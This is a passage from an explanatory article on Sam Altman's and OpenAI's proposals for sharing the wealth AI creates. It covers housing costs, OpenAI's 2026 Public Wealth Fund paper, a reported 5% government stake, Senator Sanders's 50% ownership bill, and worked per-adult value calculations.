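Abundance could plausibly raise rents. When other goods get cheaper, people have more money to compete for homes in the same places, and the supply of land doesn't grow. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that many goods would become dramatically cheaper, while the prices of luxury goods and "a few inherently limited resources like land" might rise even more dramatically. Yet he did not repeat his 2021 proposal for a land tax, which would have returned some of the landowners' gains to tenants as cash.

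In 2021, Altman included housing among the things whose price might halve every two years. By October 2025, his view had changed, and he told the economist Tyler Cowen that housing "looks super hard" and that AI had no direct way of making it cheaper soon (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He expected food to get cheaper within a decade, and bet that people would spend less on healthcare because AI would help find cures and cheap treatments. Cowen expected people to spend more on healthcare and live longer, and thought much of life would feel more expensive because rents would not fall.

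### Altman's case that people will still earn

Altman's best reply to the household example is that wages need not fall to 60. He argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that people will invent new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution, and that they have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people and not much about machines. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions* quotes him as saying he does not expect the kind of jobs apocalypse some AI companies talk about. Dealing with people takes up a huge amount of his time, and he can't imagine outsourcing it to AI anytime soon.

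He also expects AI to make individuals far more capable. He wrote in *Three Observations* that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. He told Cowen that the returns to using AI well would be "surprisingly widely distributed" and that profit margins on most goods and services would fall dramatically. He compares AI to the transistor, which spread through the whole economy and benefited almost everyone who buys electronics, though few people think about the companies that make it.

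The transistor comparison is stronger for consumers than for workers, because transistors mostly gave people better tools, whereas Altman expects AI to do many of their jobs. If everyone has the same AI, employers also have no reason to pay one person more than another for using it. According to Altman, agency, willfulness and determination would still earn a premium, but people don't have these in equal amounts.

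Fast Company Middle East argued that AI was more likely to concentrate intelligence among the few people with the resources and skills to apply it. In The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel criticised Altman's remark in "The Intelligence Age" that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Hoel called it a particularly bad historical example, because people had romanticised the job even before electric light replaced it. The remark also overlooks the period when lamplighters lost their work. People born a century later may be glad of electric light, but that did not replace the lamplighters' wages.

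At the BlackRock summit, Altman said he was not a "long-term jobs doomer" but expected the next few years to be a painful adjustment. He said the balance between labour and capital changes if people cannot outwork a computer chip, and he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it.

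## The return to public ownership in 2026

OpenAI had a rule for sharing its own wealth before Altman proposed one for the country. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. If that stake became worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

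In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, which became the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation does better than under the old caps if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because few investors would have reached their cap. It probably does worse if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is when Altman expects workers to need the most help, because investors now keep most of the gains that would have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation is also a charity that chooses what to fund, so no citizen can claim a share of its money.

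### OpenAI's policy paper

In April 2026, less than four weeks after Altman spoke at the BlackRock summit, OpenAI published a list of policy ideas, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper, so it sets out the company's position rather than Altman's personal plan. Altman did promote it. In an interview for Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he said that "these are ideas", that "agenda" was too strong a word, and that some of the ideas would be bad.

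The Public Wealth Fund would cover every citizen, including people who own no investments. It could buy long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the whole passage on the Fund in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

The American Equity Fund would have given individuals shares every year. The Public Wealth Fund would instead keep its assets and pay out what they earn, so a household short of money could not sell its stake. But citizens would own the assets only through the Fund's managers, and OpenAI did not propose who should manage the Fund or how they should vote the shares.

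OpenAI also did not say where the money would come from. Policymakers and AI companies "should work together" to decide, according to the passage that Gardels quotes. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compared the proposed fund to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. But Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go to its fund. Gardels suggested Altman's 2021 tax of 2.5% a year in shares as a source for OpenAI's proposal, but the company had not adopted that tax.

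The paper also proposes tax changes to address the payroll tax revenue lost when AI replaces workers. American employers and employees together pay 15.3% of most wages in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare. If a firm replaces an $80,000 job with software, those programmes lose about $12,200 a year. The firm may owe more corporate tax on its higher profits, but that money does not automatically fund the same programmes. Fortune reported that OpenAI suggested relying more on capital through higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income or on what it called "sustained AI-driven returns". OpenAI also raised the possibility of taxing automated labour but did not define the term. A definition would be difficult because ordinary software has replaced clerical work for decades.

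These taxes would collect much less from a fast-growing AI company than Altman's 2021 levy would. A company that loses money owes no corporate income tax, however valuable its shares are, and its owners owe no capital gains tax until they sell. The 2021 levy would take about $21 billion of stock a year from a company worth $850 billion. Companies can also disguise their profits to reduce their corporate income tax, a problem the levy avoided.

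The "right to AI" is the proposal closest to universal basic compute. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted society to treat access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. The company meant useful, affordable AI, and said that broad participation should not depend on access to the most powerful models. The right would therefore cover a decent model, though paying customers might have a much better one. Unlike Altman in 2024, OpenAI did not suggest that people could sell their access.

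Automatic safety nets would raise unemployment payments and wage insurance, without a new vote in Congress, when job losses from AI reached a preset level. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job. These benefits would fall again once conditions improved. Altman's 2021 plan tied payments to economic growth, whereas these increases would depend on harm to workers and go only to those affected. The scheme would need a way to distinguish jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a recession, unless it covered both.

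The paper doesn't give tax rates, a target size for the Fund, a plan for governing it or a timetable. In the Axios interview, Altman said large changes to the tax system were "near the edges" of the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians consider acceptable. When the interviewer asked what was most achievable, he chose expanding the energy supply and keeping electricity prices down.

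### Reports of a 5% stake

In June, politicians began discussing how much of the AI companies the public should own. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 June that President Trump would meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan noted that no legal mechanism existed for this plan. A company could perhaps donate shares under existing law, but paying the proceeds to citizens would still require Congress's approval, because the Constitution bars the Treasury from spending money without it.

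Two days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates. That is a weaker promise than a share itself, and they did not mention a fund, a tax or a percentage. They were more specific about access to AI, setting a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an AI system with broadly human-level abilities.

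Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would give Americans 50% ownership of the biggest AI companies. The companies would pay an excise tax in shares. Sanders argued that AI is built on the work of millions of people, whose posts and articles the companies used. He wanted the public to have a say in how AI develops as well as a share of the money.

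The Office of Senator Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* cites OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and a similar suggestion from its rival Anthropic as evidence that leading AI companies had endorsed the idea. This overstates their agreement. OpenAI's paper endorsed a fund of unspecified size, and did not support a law that takes half the company's shares. Altman had also argued against nationalisation in April. He told Axios that governments would once have built this technology themselves, but that a government project probably would not succeed today, which he found sad.

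In July, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* instead reports that OpenAI proposed donating between 1% and 5% and had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. Both accounts describe private talks, and neither establishes that OpenAI made a binding offer or that any other company agreed to match it.

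| | Status | Public's share | What would compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund (April) | OpenAI published it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders's bill (June) | Sanders introduced it in the Senate | 50% | A tax paid in shares |
| Stakes in AI companies (July) | Newspapers reported private talks | 5%, or 1–5% | Nothing, if companies donate the shares |

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public during these talks. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion in June. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reported that OpenAI had announced the draft filing because it expected a leak, and had not decided when to list. A public prospectus would have to disclose any firm commitment to give away 5% of the company, since the gift would dilute the stake of everyone who bought shares.

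### One gift or a yearly levy

At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. Divided among the 250 million adults in Altman's 2021 estimate, that would be a one-time grant of $170 in stock each. If the Fund instead kept the stock and paid out 4% of its value every year, each adult would receive about $7 a year.

Altman's 2021 levy would give the public a smaller stake than the gift at first, but a larger one later. If a company gives the Fund 2.5% of its shares every year and the Fund keeps them all, the public's share after *n* years is 1 − 0.975ⁿ. This share reaches 4.9% after two years, passes 5% in the third and takes about 27 years to reach the 50% that Sanders wants. The table assumes that OpenAI's value stays at $850 billion.

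| | Public's share | Value | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% once | 5% | $42.5 billion | $170 |
| 2.5% a year, after 3 years | 7.3% | $62 billion | $249 |
| 2.5% a year, after 10 years | 22.4% | $190 billion | $760 |
| 50% once | 50% | $425 billion | $1,700 |

A one-off stake also shrinks when the company issues new shares to others. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the public's 5% would become 4.5%. A yearly levy would keep adding shares to the Fund.

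The number of companies contributing matters even more than the percentage each gives. Altman's 2021 plan would have taxed land as well as American companies then worth about $50 trillion, nearly 60 times OpenAI's 2026 value. Five companies of OpenAI's size giving 5% each would provide $850 of stock per adult. Companies making a single 5% gift would need a combined value of $67.5 trillion to provide $13,500 per adult, his earlier estimate of the yearly payment. Including Alphabet and Microsoft, each worth trillions of dollars, would raise the amount considerably, but it would still be a single transfer.

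Existing shareholders would pay for the gift, and the OpenAI Foundation is one of the largest. If it still held the 26% it received in October 2025, it would bear about $11 billion of the cost. The Foundation, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, would be giving that money to citizens of one rich country.

### A government that owns what it regulates

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) pointed to a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from a company it regulates. Officials may have to decide whether to delay a powerful model until it is safer. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. If a delay cut the company's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion, or $17 per adult. Few voters would notice, though officials responsible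 for the Fund's results might. A 50% stake would lose $170 per adult. The conflict therefore grows as the public's benefit grows, and a fund large enough to replace lost wages would give most voters a financial reason to oppose strict rules.

Sanders sees ownership as a way to control the companies. He said the American people "should be able to stop what's bad", and a public shareholder with half the votes, unlike one with 5%, could block a product without waiting for a new law. Supporters of a small stake could reply that the government already profits from the companies it regulates, since the 21% corporate tax gives it a larger claim on their profits than 5% of the shares would. That is a fair point about profitable companies, but a shareholder also gains from a rising share price years before there are profits to tax.

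The public's stake could also lose value. If OpenAI's value halved, each adult's $170 would become $85, and the government might face pressure to rescue a company in which every citizen had a stake. Free Press Journal reported that the plan would rely on donated shares and avoid taxpayer funding, so the public would lose none of its own money unless the government rescued the company. OpenAI's paper also suggested diversified investments, which would make the Fund safer. But a diversified Fund would provide less insurance against lower wages, because shares in AI companies would probably gain most if AI took people's jobs.

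### Whether OpenAI means it

Some critics thought OpenAI was making its proposals to gain goodwill. The Next Web noted that the April paper came out as the company prepared for its listing and faced scrutiny over its conversion from a nonprofit. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* argued that the company had designed its proposals to appeal to the party that might win the midterm elections. The reported stake could be suspected of the same motive. Giving up $42.5 billion could leave shareholders better off if it secured friendly regulation or weakened support for a bill that would take ten times as much. Asking competitors to match the gift would also protect OpenAI from being the only company to give up a stake.

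The idea is older than OpenAI's listing. Altman proposed a tax paid in shares in 2021, and the White House talks had lasted more than a year if Free Press Journal's account is right. He therefore probably didn't invent the idea to help sell shares, but this history doesn't explain why the compulsory yearly tax became a voluntary gift. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the debate, but she didn't consider that a reason to dismiss the paper. She agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind.

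Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, was harsher. He wrote that such large social changes would need a great deal of political work and would not simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. On that reading, he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that a company can support ambitious policies that are unlikely to pass while it resists modest rules that might. Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", partly because its section on helping workers start businesses with AI gave no role to state or federal government.

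Leicht wanted the AI industry to put its lobbying money behind the proposals. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, pointed out that OpenAI's leaders were funding something else. The company's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law. Calvin still thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier documents, and he liked its suggestions for auditing AI systems and reporting incidents. Gardels went further, calling it more visionary and comprehensive than anything politicians had produced. Both defences are reasonable for a discussion paper, but neither addresses Leicht's complaint about lobbying.

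### Grants for further research

OpenAI's main published follow-up has been research funding. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. The projects share $1 million and up to another $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models.

Several of the projects address questions that the April paper left open. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, will study how AI could change government revenue from wages, profits and capital gains, and compare ways to tax them. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of shared ownership, including employee ownership, pensions and social wealth funds. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when an entire occupation changes, which could help with triggering safety nets automatically.

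Altman returned to the subject in early September, at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. He told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that OpenAI wanted the whole global economy to succeed, adding, "We do not want to suck up all value." In the remarks Axios reported, he did not say how much OpenAI would give up or who would receive it. The funded projects will run for six months and report their results in 2027.
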